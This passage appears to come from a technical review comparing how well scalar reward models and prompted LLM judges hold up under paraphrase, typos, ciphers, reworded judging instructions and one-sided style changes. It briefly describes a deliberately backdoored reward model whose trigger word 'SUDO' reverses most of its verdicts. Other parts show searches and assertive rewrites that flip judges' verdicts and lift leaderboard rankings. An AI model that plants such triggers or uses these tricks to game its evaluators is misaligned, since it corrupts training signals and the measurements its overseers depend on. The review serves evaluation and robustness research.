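The critic is steadier under the ciphers, the format swap and especially the appended code, while the scalar model is steadier when distracting text comes before the prompt or when the code is minified. They are about equally steady under typos, each losing between 3 and 6 points under all five types. Averaged over 24 of the changes, the scalar model loses 11.8 points and the critic 8.3. Without the appended code, the average losses fall to 8.9 and 7.2, so this one rather artificial edit to Python programs accounts for about half of the critic's advantage.

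The critic may do better with appended code because it receives both responses, which makes it easier to detect that they contain the same programs and differ only in order. A scalar model has to determine from one response alone which return statement runs first. The test can't confirm this explanation, because the critic also gives its verdict as a letter and was trained differently. It is unclear how much training data the two models share.

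The format swap hints that the judges' training matters. The four Skywork models in the test, two scalar and two generative, lost between 15 and 23 points when the boxed answers and the "# Answer" headings changed places. None of the other six judges lost more than 13 points, and one gained a point. On this change, the size of the drop was more closely related to the developer than to the kind of judge. Skywork's scalar and generative models may have learned the same habit from similar data.

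### Is brittleness common to every kind?

*reWordBench* concludes that scalar and generative judges "suffer from similar drops". Neither kind is safe, since both include models that fail badly on simple edits. The drops are similar for the homoglyphs and the misleading comments, but "similar" is too strong for the ciphers and the appended code, where the scalar models did clearly worse.

That difference still doesn't show that a generative output makes a judge steadier. Two of the three generative judges have 70 billion parameters, while the largest scalar model has 27 billion, and a bigger model is likely to be better at reading a cipher. Size can't explain everything, because the 8-billion-parameter critic lost no more under Rot-13 than the 70-billion-parameter Self-taught-evaluator. But all three generative judges were pairwise, so the advantage could come from seeing both responses. The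 verdicts came from the probabilities of "A" and "B", so the test doesn't show whether writing a critique first would have helped.

A later experiment, in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), controls for more of these differences. The researchers rebuilt the benchmark from its published description because the original data were not public. They trained a scalar and a pairwise model from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on the same preference pairs, about 60,000 in total. The pairwise model takes the prompt and both responses as input and outputs a letter, so it resembles a generative judge that writes no critique.

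| Test | Scalar model (%) | Pairwise model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the training source | 74.6 | 74.6 |
| RewardBench | 79.1 | 81.2 |
| Rebuilt *reWordBench* | 61.5 | 60.0 |

The two models are about equally accurate on familiar data. The pairwise model leads by 2 points on RewardBench but trails by 1.5 after the changes. The drops of about 18 and 21 points are rough because the two benchmarks average their results differently, but comparing the models on the same benchmark is fair. With the same base model and data, seeing both responses and answering with a letter did not make the model more robust to the changes. The ranking is not settled, since the pairwise model was 2.9 points ahead under CROME, a training method that Srivastava and colleagues propose for greater robustness.

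This result makes it less likely that pairing alone explains the Skywork critic's advantage. Pairing could still help with particular edits, such as appended code, because an average over many changes can hide a large effect on one of them.

Zang and colleagues provide another comparison at equal size, with newer models. Their audit includes Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a generative judge of two responses, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a trained scalar model. On chat questions, replacing words in the responses with synonyms lowered the generative judge's confidence by an effect size of 0.11 and the scalar model's by 0.35. For translation, the effects were 0.14 and 0.44.

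Length and layout had the opposite pattern. Longer responses reduced the generative judge's confidence (an effect of 0.21), as did a Markdown layout (0.17), even though it was prompted to ignore length and formatting. Both changes made the scalar model more confident (−0.20 and −0.11). These figures can't rank the two models overall, because each effect size is relative to how much that model's own confidence varies, and only the scalar model was trained specifically as a judge. They suggest that one judge can be steadier than another when the wording changes but less steady when the layout changes.

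Which of two Skywork models seems steadier against typos depends on the test. In the audit by Zang and colleagues, typos significantly lowered the confidence of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but not that of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. In *reWordBench*, typos lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 3 to 6 points and the larger one's by 11 to 19. This may be partly because the audit puts typos only in the prompt, while *reWordBench* also puts them in both responses. The larger model's strangely low starting accuracy may also contribute.

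### Ordinary paraphrases and hostile ones

Paraphrasing is the change closest to normal use, because a policy can phrase the same content in many ways. In the results above, the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from 91% to 75% on paraphrased pairs. The share of its correct verdicts that paraphrasing reversed is between 18% (16 of every 91), if paraphrasing corrected none of the model's mistakes, and 27% (25 of every 91), if it corrected all of them.

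Some of these reversals may not be the judge's fault. The researchers made only small-scale manual checks of the paraphrases, and many RewardBench pairs depend on a single detail that a rewrite can obscure. In one published example from the transcribed versions, "Dolphin and shark" became "Dolphin in Shark", which a judge could reasonably mark down.

Paraphrases disrupt reward models' judgements more when a search selects them for that effect. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tested repeated rewriting by GPT-4o and the addition of phrases of warning and praise. The table gives the results for 2,312 pairs of responses from Anthropic's harmlessness data, in which human labellers had chosen the better response.

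| Scalar model | Correct before any edit (%) | Correct verdicts reversed by paraphrase (%) | Correct verdicts reversed by added phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9 | 30.7 | 26.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 63.8 | 37.8 | 33.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9 | 41.0 | 36.0 |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0 | 53.2 | 76.0 |

The models that agreed more often with the labels were also harder to flip. Score margins may explain this. A model that is right on only 53% of pairs is barely better than guessing, and many of its correct verdicts may rest on score differences small enough for a few new words to reverse. The most stable model in the table had been deliberately poisoned, which is why the study included it. Its training data contained a hidden trigger that the rewording test did not reveal, and inserting the word "SUDO" into the prompt reversed 92.5% of its correct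 verdicts.

Three of the four models have higher reversal rates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, but the rates there are harder to interpret. The search reversed 63.1% of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's correct verdicts on this set. However, before any edit the model preferred the labelled answer in only 28.4% of pairs, far worse than guessing, so the 63.1% covers only the minority of pairs on which it happened to agree with the labels.

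All four models are scalar, so neither dataset allows a comparison between kinds of reward model. The gap between 41% here and 18 to 27% for an ordinary paraphrase also has several causes, since the Skywork models and the questions differ. The search would probably still find more flips than an ordinary paraphrase, because it keeps rewriting until one occurs.

The study then looks for signs of these flips inside the models. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, most of them inactive for any given text. A classifier using these features distinguished the paraphrased pairs that flipped the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's preference from the original pairs with 94.6% accuracy, compared with only 50.9% when it used the model's raw internal activity. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases, so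 part of this success depended on GPT-4o's style.

Repairing the verdicts was harder than detecting the edits. Adjusting the score with a correction learned from the features restored 81.3% of the verdicts that the added phrases had reversed, but only 20.5% of those reversed by paraphrase. Directly suppressing the suspicious features restored 29.5% of the paraphrase reversals, but it also made 14.2% of the model's correct verdicts on unedited pairs wrong. Paraphrase is harder to correct for because it spreads its effect over many ordinary words, some of which the model needs to judge the answer, while an added warning is a single conspicuous phrase.

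## Rewording the request or the judge's instructions

Users phrase the same request in many ways, and a good reward model should rank the responses in the same order each time. Most of the changes in *reWordBench* alter the responses as well as the prompt, so they can't isolate the effect of rewording the request. RMGAP, the benchmark Zhou and Li published in May 2026, keeps the responses fixed and rewords only the request. Generative judges also depend on the wording of their judging instructions, which ordinary scalar models do not take.

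### Four responses and twelve requests

RMGAP has 1,097 instances covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each one, language models wrote four responses to the same prompt in styles that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A model then wrote four new requests, each describing a situation that one of the responses suits best. In an instance about armed robbery, a short, formal definition suits someone drafting legal documents, and a long, chatty explanation suits someone planning a workshop for teenagers. Each request also has two paraphrases, so there are 12 requests per instance.

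Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the judge scores the best-suited response strictly higher than another response. Best-of-four accuracy requires the best-suited response to score higher than all three others. Consistency is the identical-ranking rate described earlier, which requires all four responses to stay in the same order under all three phrasings. If neighbouring responses swap independently with probability q under each new phrasing, as in the earlier example, consistency is (1 − q)⁶. The last column of the table gives the q that would produce each judge's consistency. Some swaps are harmless, because a request determines which response is best but not how the other three should rank.

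| Judge | Method | Pairwise accuracy (%) | Best of four (%) | Consistency (%) | Equivalent q (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | scalar | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | scalar | 62.68 | 39.26 | 60.36 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | verifier | 66.81 | 43.82 | 34.58 | 16 |
| Qwen3-235B | listwise | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | listwise | 67.83 | 46.75 | 10.08 | 32 |
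| Qwen3-235B | pointwise | 58.08 | 34.61 | 40.01 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | pointwise | 52.51 | 29.15 | 42.26 | 13 |

The verifier judges whether a single response is good, and its score is the probability of "YES". The pointwise judges give each response a whole number from 1 to 10. The listwise judges receive all four responses and output a ranking such as "B>D>A>C". None of them writes a critique. Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations: eight scalar models, 14 generative judges and two DPO models.

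### Do scalar models balance the two best?

Zhou and Li conclude that scalar models achieve the best balance of accuracy and consistency. The first row of the table supports this conclusion. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model is as accurate as Qwen3-235B in listwise mode and far more consistent, although Qwen3-235B has about 30 times as many parameters.

Much of that gap, however, comes from the listwise format. Qwen3-235B's consistency rises from 16% to 40% when it grades the responses one at a time. Ranking four responses in a single output is harder because there are 24 possible orders and one misplaced letter changes the result. Zhou and Li also shuffled the responses before the judge ranked them. If each phrasing had its own shuffle, the listwise judges faced a new order as well as a new wording, and their low consistency partly reflects sensitivity to order. The benchmark has no baseline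 of repeated runs that could separate the effects of order and wording.

The pointwise judges are at a different disadvantage, because a tie counts as an error. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a pairwise accuracy of only 30% in this mode, so it must give equal grades to at least 40% of pairs if it does at least as well as guessing on the rest. Ties could also explain why DeepSeek-V3.2 is 15 points less accurate when it grades than when it ranks. Counting each tie as half correct would close that gap if the model tied on 31% of pairs.

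Several pointwise judges do worst on writing. Frequent ties are a more likely explanation than Zhou and Li's suggestion that long, varied texts distract generative judges, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 33% on writing in pointwise mode, and distraction alone would only lower its score to 50%. Ties may also inflate consistency, since a judge that gives every response a 7 can rank them identically under every phrasing.

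The fairest comparison is between the scalar Skywork model and the Qwen2.5 verifier. Both score one response at a time on a fine scale, so neither response order nor ties can explain why Skywork is 58% consistent and the verifier 35%. They are close in size and only three points apart in accuracy. The biggest remaining difference is that Skywork was trained on preference pairs, while the verifier, like all the generative judges in the test, is a general-purpose model with a prompt. The verifier's question may also lower its consistency. All four responses are good, so their probabilities of "YES" may be close together, which would make it easy for rewording to change their ranking.

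RMGAP is therefore good evidence that a trained scalar model can be steadier than a prompted general-purpose model, but it does not show how a generative judge with comparable training would perform.

The scalar and generative models also overlap in consistency. Three scalar models with accuracies between 65% and 68% have consistencies of only 49% to 52%, and three generative configurations score between 49% and 60%. One scalar model has a consistency of 0.60%. It is probably RM-Mistral-7B, whose accuracy also matches that of a random ranker, so it may not have run correctly.

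A separate test casts some doubt on how far the Skywork model's accuracy generalises. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, took every pairing of ten reward models, found the responses on which the two models disagreed most, and had Claude Sonnet 4 pick the better response. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B agreed with Claude on 37.6% of its cases and came seventh. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, which is less accurate on RMGAP, agreed on 49.9%. Because the test selects cases where two models conflict, the average across the ten models is about 50%, and the figures are useful for ranking the models but not for estimating their everyday accuracy.

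Some of the inconsistency may also come from the paraphrases rather than the judges. One RMGAP request begins "Hey, could you explain armed robbery", and its best-suited response is informal. A paraphrase begins "Please describe" and asks for plain everyday language. It keeps the content but loses the casual tone, which was a clue to the style the user wanted. The automatic check on paraphrases requires only an embedding similarity of 0.70, which would not catch such a shift, although people did inspect a fifth of the instances.

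### Consistent because the request hardly matters

The two DPO models have consistencies of 58.76% and 55.87%, about as high as those of the better scalar models. Their pairwise accuracies are only 55.38% and 54.48%, and they pick the best of four about 30% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

A judge that ignored the request would be perfectly consistent on RMGAP but no more accurate than guessing. The DPO models seem closer to this extreme than the scalar models do.

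The way DPO models compute a reward may explain this. The implicit reward adds up a log-ratio for every token in the response, and each ratio depends on the request and on all the earlier tokens of the response. RMGAP requests average between 130 and 220 tokens, depending on the domain, and responses average between 410 and 1,450. Once a response is under way, its earlier text already establishes its style, so the request may have little influence on most of the ratios. Zhou and Li did not test this explanation, but they compared a scalar and a DPO model from the same Tulu 3 family, both with 8 billion parameters, and the scalar model did better on all three measures. Its accuracy was 7 points higher, so less of its consistency comes from ignoring the request.

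### Rewording the judge's instructions

A prompted judge's instructions state the question, the criteria and the permitted answers. Developers normally fix these instructions before a training run, so they do not vary between responses as users' requests do. The choice between two equally good wordings is still arbitrary. If the choice of wording changes many verdicts, policies trained with different wordings may learn different habits, and two evaluations of the same chatbot may disagree.

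Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measure how rewording the instructions affects 25 judges from eight vendors. They give a judge each of 880 items under two instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and run each instruction twice. To find the agreement lost to rewording, they subtract the judge's agreement across the two wordings from its agreement with itself on an identical prompt. They exclude results where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time, because a very noisy judge has little agreement left to lose.

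| Task | What the judge receives | Answers | Agreement lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | one summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Coherence, grades merged into high and low | one summary | two | 7.4 |
| Factuality | one statement | yes or no | 5.7 |
| Preference | two responses | A or B | 4.5 |
| Relevance | two passages | A or B | 3.4 |

Agreement fell most when judges graded summaries on a five-point scale. Merging the grades into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) removed almost three fifths of that drop, so the number of available answers accounts for most of it. Most changes moved a grade by one point.

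The table is only weak evidence that pairwise judging is steadier than pointwise judging. Factuality and preference both have two possible answers, and their losses differ by only 1.2 points, about the standard error of either figure. The tasks also use different items. A developer who wants stable verdicts may therefore gain more from giving the judge fewer answers to choose from than from showing it two responses.

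Models from the same vendor tend to share training data and behave similarly, so Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the judges by vendor when they computed the uncertainty. They had set 2 points as the smallest loss that would matter in practice. Only the losses for coherence and factuality clearly exceeded this threshold. Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions mean exactly the same thing, so a slight difference in meaning could account for part of the loss.

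A much smaller experiment found a larger effect on pairwise verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges compare responses to ten questions, 20 times under each of two templates. The most frequent winner differed between templates in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. However, one template also told the judge to work step by step, so the templates differed in more than wording. With only 20 trials per template, the winner of a close comparison could also change by chance.

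### Rubrics and scales

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) changed the presentation of a rubric, which describes what each grade means, without changing its criteria. Their judges wrote feedback and then a grade from 1 to 5. The researchers listed the grade descriptions from 5 down to 1, shuffled them, or replaced the digits with letters or Roman numerals. Across four test sets, these edits changed 16% to 28% of GPT-4o's grades, mostly by one point, and 28% to 46% of Qwen3-8B's.

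Li and colleagues conclude that more powerful judges tend to be more robust, but in the *JudgeSense* results, size did not predict the loss among Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The findings may differ because Li and colleagues compare grades from the edited prompt directly with grades from the original, so a judge's ordinary noise counts as sensitivity to the edit. Smaller judges can be much noisier. In *JudgeSense*, Qwen3-8B repeated its coherence grade on an identical prompt only 73% of the time, compared with 98% for Qwen3-32B.

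One possible remedy is to stop the judge from reinterpreting the rubric each time. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) converts the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and then adjusts the distribution of the resulting scores. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this method was less sensitive to a reordered or paraphrased rubric than methods that use the rubric's text directly.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the rubric's text, without seeing the response, predicted judges' verdicts better than chance. This need not be a fault, since a good judge would fail more responses on harder criteria. But it means two judges could often agree just because they react to the rubric in the same way.

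The range of the grading scale matters most when quality is subjective. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six language models grade the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. They rescaled the grades and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores match exactly. A judge's agreement with itself across the three scales averaged at least about 0.94 on sentence similarity and toxicity, but only 0.74 on the open-ended questions of MT-Bench, where Mistral-7B scored 0.48. The judges sampled their outputs at a temperature of 1, so some of the disagreement is noise that would also appear on a single scale.

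The researchers also compared the judges' average grades with those of 12 people on 150 items. Agreement was 0.853 on the scale to 5, 0.805 on the scale to 10 and 0.840 on the scale to 100. The best scale varied by task; on MT-Bench it was the scale to 10. These results give some support for using a 0–5 scale by default, but developers should check it on their own task.

### When a new wording changes the ranking

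Unstable grades might do little harm if they averaged out over many items. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested both individual grades and the rankings built from them. They wrote each judge prompt in five equivalent ways and ran the prompts on five models, giving 825 combinations of task, model and wording. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

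Five runs of the same prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, kappa averaged 0.40 in the breakdown by type of judge, although the study's text gives 0.24. Ten human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. Agreement between wordings was highest when the judges checked whether an answer followed from given evidence (0.69), and was about 0.3 or lower when they rated general quality.

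Kappa can exaggerate the problem. It counts a move from 7 to 8 as complete disagreement, and it can be low when nearly all answers are "Yes", even if few verdicts change. On yes-or-no questions, the original prompt's verdict matched the majority of the five wordings in 94.7% of cases. On graded questions, it matched in only 44%, partly because many items had no majority grade.

Subasic and colleagues then ranked four language models under each wording of the judge's prompt. On one set of conversations, the ranking never changed. On factual questions from SQuAD v2, positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings, and Qwen3.6-Plus ranged from first place to last. Yet the judges' individual grades were more stable on factual correctness than on conversation. The four models probably answered the factual questions about equally well, so small changes in their averages were enough to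 reorder them.

No wording was clearly the best. On three datasets with human grades, the best wording's correlation with those grades was at most 0.02 higher than the original's. Averaging the judge's grades across all five wordings helped more, raising the correlation from 0.44 to 0.54 on one dataset and from 0.49 to about 0.55 on the other two. The average takes five judgements per item, and the study did not compare it with an average of five sampled judgements from a single wording, so the gain may come from repeated judging rather than from varying the wording.

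## Changing the style of one response only

A judge's bias for or against a style has its full effect when only one response has that style. This is common in practice, since one chatbot may sound more confident than another. In April 2025, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst published a test of whether pairwise judging makes this problem worse. They found that restyling one response reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of verdicts based on separate scores. All their judges were prompted language models, not trained scalar reward models.

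### One model, two ways of asking

The Amherst researchers used the same models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, in two roles. As a pairwise judge, the model receives both responses and picks the better one. As a scorer, it grades each response separately from 1 to 7, and the response with the higher grade wins. Using the same models in both roles removes the differences in size and training that complicate many other comparisons.

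Another language model then rewrote the less-preferred response in one of three styles. The assertive version had to sound authoritative and leave no room for doubt. The wordier version used dense sentences and technical vocabulary, and the flattering version was extremely polite and supportive. The instructions told the model not to change facts or figures, or even correct mistakes. For example, one MT-Bench answer says that 15 people boarded a bus at the terminal, when the correct number is 38. The assertive version reads "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal."

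Another experiment tested whether style could hide a real defect. It used 400 prompts from IF-Eval, a test whose requirements a program can check, such as a word limit or a list of bullet points. Each prompt had one response that met every requirement and three that broke them with increasing severity. Before restyling, both methods usually ranked the compliant response higher, especially when the defect was severe. The researchers then made only the defective responses more assertive. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply at the two milder levels, while the accuracy of the scores barely changed. The levels are somewhat rough, though, because in a published example about a camera advertisement, the responses at the two milder levels both fail the same requirement, to put a few words in capitals.

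The researchers also tried to manipulate a leaderboard. They ranked six chatbots on MT-Bench with Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into a ranking, and converted the separate scores into wins and losses so that both methods could use it. They then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive. GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably under pairwise judging, while the ranking moved less under scoring. However, the researchers list GPT-4, the strongest of the six, among the low-ranked chatbots under scoring. Unless this is a slip, the scoring leaderboard was also less accurate, and the researchers edited the answers of different chatbots for each method.

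### Does a new tone leave the quality alone?

Each step in the argument for scoring responses separately needs some qualification. The argument is that restyling a response doesn't change the quality being judged, so a judge that reverses its verdict has made a mistake, and that separate scoring is more robust because it leads to fewer reversals.

Tone is irrelevant to whether a response keeps to a word limit, but it may affect which response is better overall. For example, a confident tone may well improve an advertisement.

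Assertive rewriting can also change what a response claims. One original answer in the Amherst data says that Arctic summer temperatures rarely rise above zero and winter temperatures frequently drop below −30°C. In the assertive version, summer temperatures "barely touch zero", the word "frequently" is gone, and cold dominates most of the year "without exception". These edits change the strength of the claims, as did those Chen and colleagues used to test whether judges notice overclaiming. But they mostly make the answer worse, so they do not justify a judge's switch to it. Calling the wrong bus answer indisputable, for example, gives the reader less reason to check it. The argument is weaker when the original answer hedged without good reason, because removing the hedge could then improve it.

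*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) isolates the effect of expressed doubt by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" to responses without changing the answer. Nine people marked the answers as correct or incorrect using a reference answer. Their accuracy was 87.3% on both plain and confident answers and 87.0% on doubtful ones. Expressed doubt therefore seems to be merely a matter of style when people judge only whether an answer is correct.

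Changing the style of only one response had a larger effect on language models. The table shows how often a correct verdict became incorrect when only the correct response expressed doubt.

| Judge | One answer graded alone (%) | Two responses compared (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.6 | 6.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.0 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 47.3 | 30.5 |

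The two columns come from different tasks. In the first, the judge marks GPT-4's answers to factual questions and has a reference answer. In the second, it compares different responses to the same instruction, with no reference answer. The table therefore can't be used to rank the methods, but it shows that a judge can be biased by tone even when it grades answers separately.

Surprisingly, all five pairwise judges became more accurate when only the incorrect response used stock phrases of certainty. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 95.1%. The Amherst rewrites probably succeeded because of something beyond such phrases, such as their vivid wording and emphasis, although the judges and tasks also differ.

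### When fewer flips only mean more ties

The Amherst researchers also compared IF-Eval responses that met exactly the same requirements but differed in style. The scores tied on 85% to 93% of these pairs, but the pairwise judgements tied on only 2% to 7%. If only compliance counts, a tie is correct, and the pairwise judges were choosing between the responses on style.

But frequent ties can also make a judge look steadier than it is. Suppose a model's underlying assessment puts the better response 1 point ahead. A confident tone then adds an average of 1 point to the worse response, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average lead falls to zero. A pairwise judge that has to choose will flip half the time. Now suppose a scorer makes the same assessment, with the same bias, but its grades tie whenever the lead is less than half a point. It prefers the worse response only if the lead drops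 below −0.5, and the probability of that is

Φ(−0.5 / 0.5) = Φ(−1) = 16%.

The scorer gives a tie in another 68% of cases. If ties do not count as flips, it appears three times as stable, even though the tone influenced its assessment just as much.

The experiment with defective responses is the best reply to this objection. The compliant response had to get a higher grade than the defective one, so a tie counted as a failure. The scores still kept their accuracy when the defective response became more assertive, which coarse grades alone can't explain. The experiment doesn't show how well separate scores reflect subtler differences, since the defect was a broken formatting rule, which could be caught with a checklist.

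### The differences that ties conceal

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, October 2026) tests a subtler difference by examining whether judges can tell when a response makes good use of what the user said earlier. In one example from the benchmark, a user first insists on an online college course and later agrees to a hybrid one. The correct response recommends a hybrid course, while the faulty response still filters for online courses. The two responses are meant to be similar in style, completeness and factual accuracy.

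Five language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, judged 403 such pairs. They scored each response from 1 to 5 and also compared the two responses in each pair directly, once in each order. The published pairwise accuracy is 89.0%, and the order consistency is 90.5%. Each inconsistent pair adds one correct and one incorrect verdict, so the split below follows from these two figures.

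| Outcome | Separate scores (%) | Pairwise, both orders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response preferred | 63.0 | 84.3 |
| No clear preference | 35.9 | 9.5 |
| Faulty response preferred | 1.1 | 6.3 |

The scores rarely ranked the wrong response higher, but they tied on more than a third of the pairs. Settling every tie with a coin toss would bring their accuracy to 81%, still eight points below pairwise judging. The same models could detect differences between some of the tied responses when they judged them pairwise. The pairwise judges must have been right on at least 69% of the tied pairs, even if they were right on every other pair.

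This result does not contradict the Amherst one, because PersEvalBench keeps style roughly constant and so measures whether a model can tell a correct response from a faulty one, not whether it resists a misleading tone. PersEvalBench also cautions that placing the two responses side by side makes the fault easier to find. High pairwise accuracy therefore does not show that a model could recognise the fault in a single response, as it would have to when checking a chatbot's answers one by one.

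A finer scale can still leave many ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of responses to real users' prompts. GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but gave both the same score in 59.8% of pairs. When it compared the same responses side by side and could declare a tie, it did so in 3.9% of pairs. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one response. Pairwise judging chose the favoured response in 78.5% of these. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% where the labelled difference was small to 94.1% where it was large.

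These ties depend more on the format than on the model. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three language models judged 15,406 responses using five formats. On the 0–100 scale, each model used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores, and most of the scores it gave were multiples of five. The paper converts the chance that two random responses get the same score into a number of equally used grades, so a one-in-seven chance is equivalent to seven grades. By this measure, the 0–100 scale was equivalent to 7 to 10 grades and the 1–5 scale to 3 to 4. The format accounted for 97% of the variation in how often scores tied, and the choice of model for 0.4%.

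In the same experiment, the two comparative formats picked the same best response as the reference less often than the 0–100 scores did. This is weak evidence against pairwise judging, because each pair appeared in only one order and the models favoured responses in particular positions.

A developer can avoid most ties by averaging the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If a model assigns a probability of 60% to a grade of 4 and 40% to a grade of 5, the average is 4.4. Averaging also removes some of the stability that comes from ties, since even a slight preference for a confident tone can then decide the verdict.

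### Other comparisons of the two methods

An earlier study, *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024), suggests that scoring responses separately has some advantage even without ties. It compared this method with pairwise judging on two kinds of data. The adversarial part of LLMBar has 319 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks good but does not. MT-Bench contains ordinary chatbot answers. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human labels.

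| Judge | LLMBar, scores (%) | LLMBar, pairwise (%) | MT-Bench, scores (%) | MT-Bench, pairwise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Scoring did better than pairwise comparison on the adversarial pairs and worse on the ordinary ones. Jeong and colleagues liken this to a job interview, where an interviewer who compares two candidates directly may focus on which one speaks more fluently, but the comparison is useful when both speak equally well. Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. Of these, 64 accurately described the worse response's weaknesses, so the judge had found the faults but given them too little weight.

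The scoring methods also differed between the two datasets. The LLMBar results used probability-weighted scores, which rarely tie, while the MT-Bench results used plain grades. Ties therefore can't explain why scoring did better on LLMBar, but they may explain part of why it did worse on MT-Bench. Scoring's advantage on LLMBar also shrank from 16 points with GPT-3.5-turbo to 2 points, or only six pairs, with GPT-4o.

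Separate scoring does not always resist misleading style better than pairwise comparison does. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a model rating its own answers from 1 to 10 preferred longer ones even when they were factually wrong, so its developers switched to pairwise judging in both orders. Bansal, Dang and Grover found the same pattern in people in *Peering Through Preferences* (2024). Their annotators gave denser responses higher ratings, but preferred accurate ones when they compared two responses directly.

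The evidence on newer models is mixed, and most of it concerns length. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured the length bias of 21 pairwise judges on MT-Bench and found none above 0.011, which it describes as an order of magnitude below effects from 2023. It used a single judging prompt and one way of measuring length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found much larger effects when it padded responses. Three of its judges favoured the longer version, with biases between 0.24 and 0.44, while Claude slightly favoured the shorter one (−0.12) and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). All of them usually preferred the longer response when the shorter one was incomplete, so a preference for length is sometimes correct.

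Neither result compares pairwise judging with scoring on the same restyled responses. The evidence for the gap between 35% and 9% still comes from open models from 2024. The shrinking gap on LLMBar suggests that it could be smaller for current models.

### Length and style in trained scalar models

Trained scalar reward models rarely give two responses the same score, so ties seldom keep their judgements stable when the style of one response changes. The human choices they were trained on may also have favoured certain styles.

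*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four scalar models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork's preference data, and three prompted pairwise judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each of 100 questions per style, a language model rewrote a response to make it longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. All seven models compared the two rewritten versions, so neither version had an advantage just from being rewritten. Three people also judged each pair, as a direct check on whether the style was irrelevant.

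The scalar models strongly favoured lists, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. For technical jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. Across all five styles, they disagreed on 39.4% of pairs on average.

The prompted judges preferred the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The scalar models chose it slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs. The prompted judges' other large departures from human preferences were on length and vagueness. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the format, because the prompted judges were different models and received both responses together. It does suggest that replacing one kind of judge with the other may exchange one style bias for another.

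The training data explain some of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response had a list, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the presence of a style had an average correlation of +0.36 with the scalar models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The models apparently learned much stronger preferences from modest patterns in the data.

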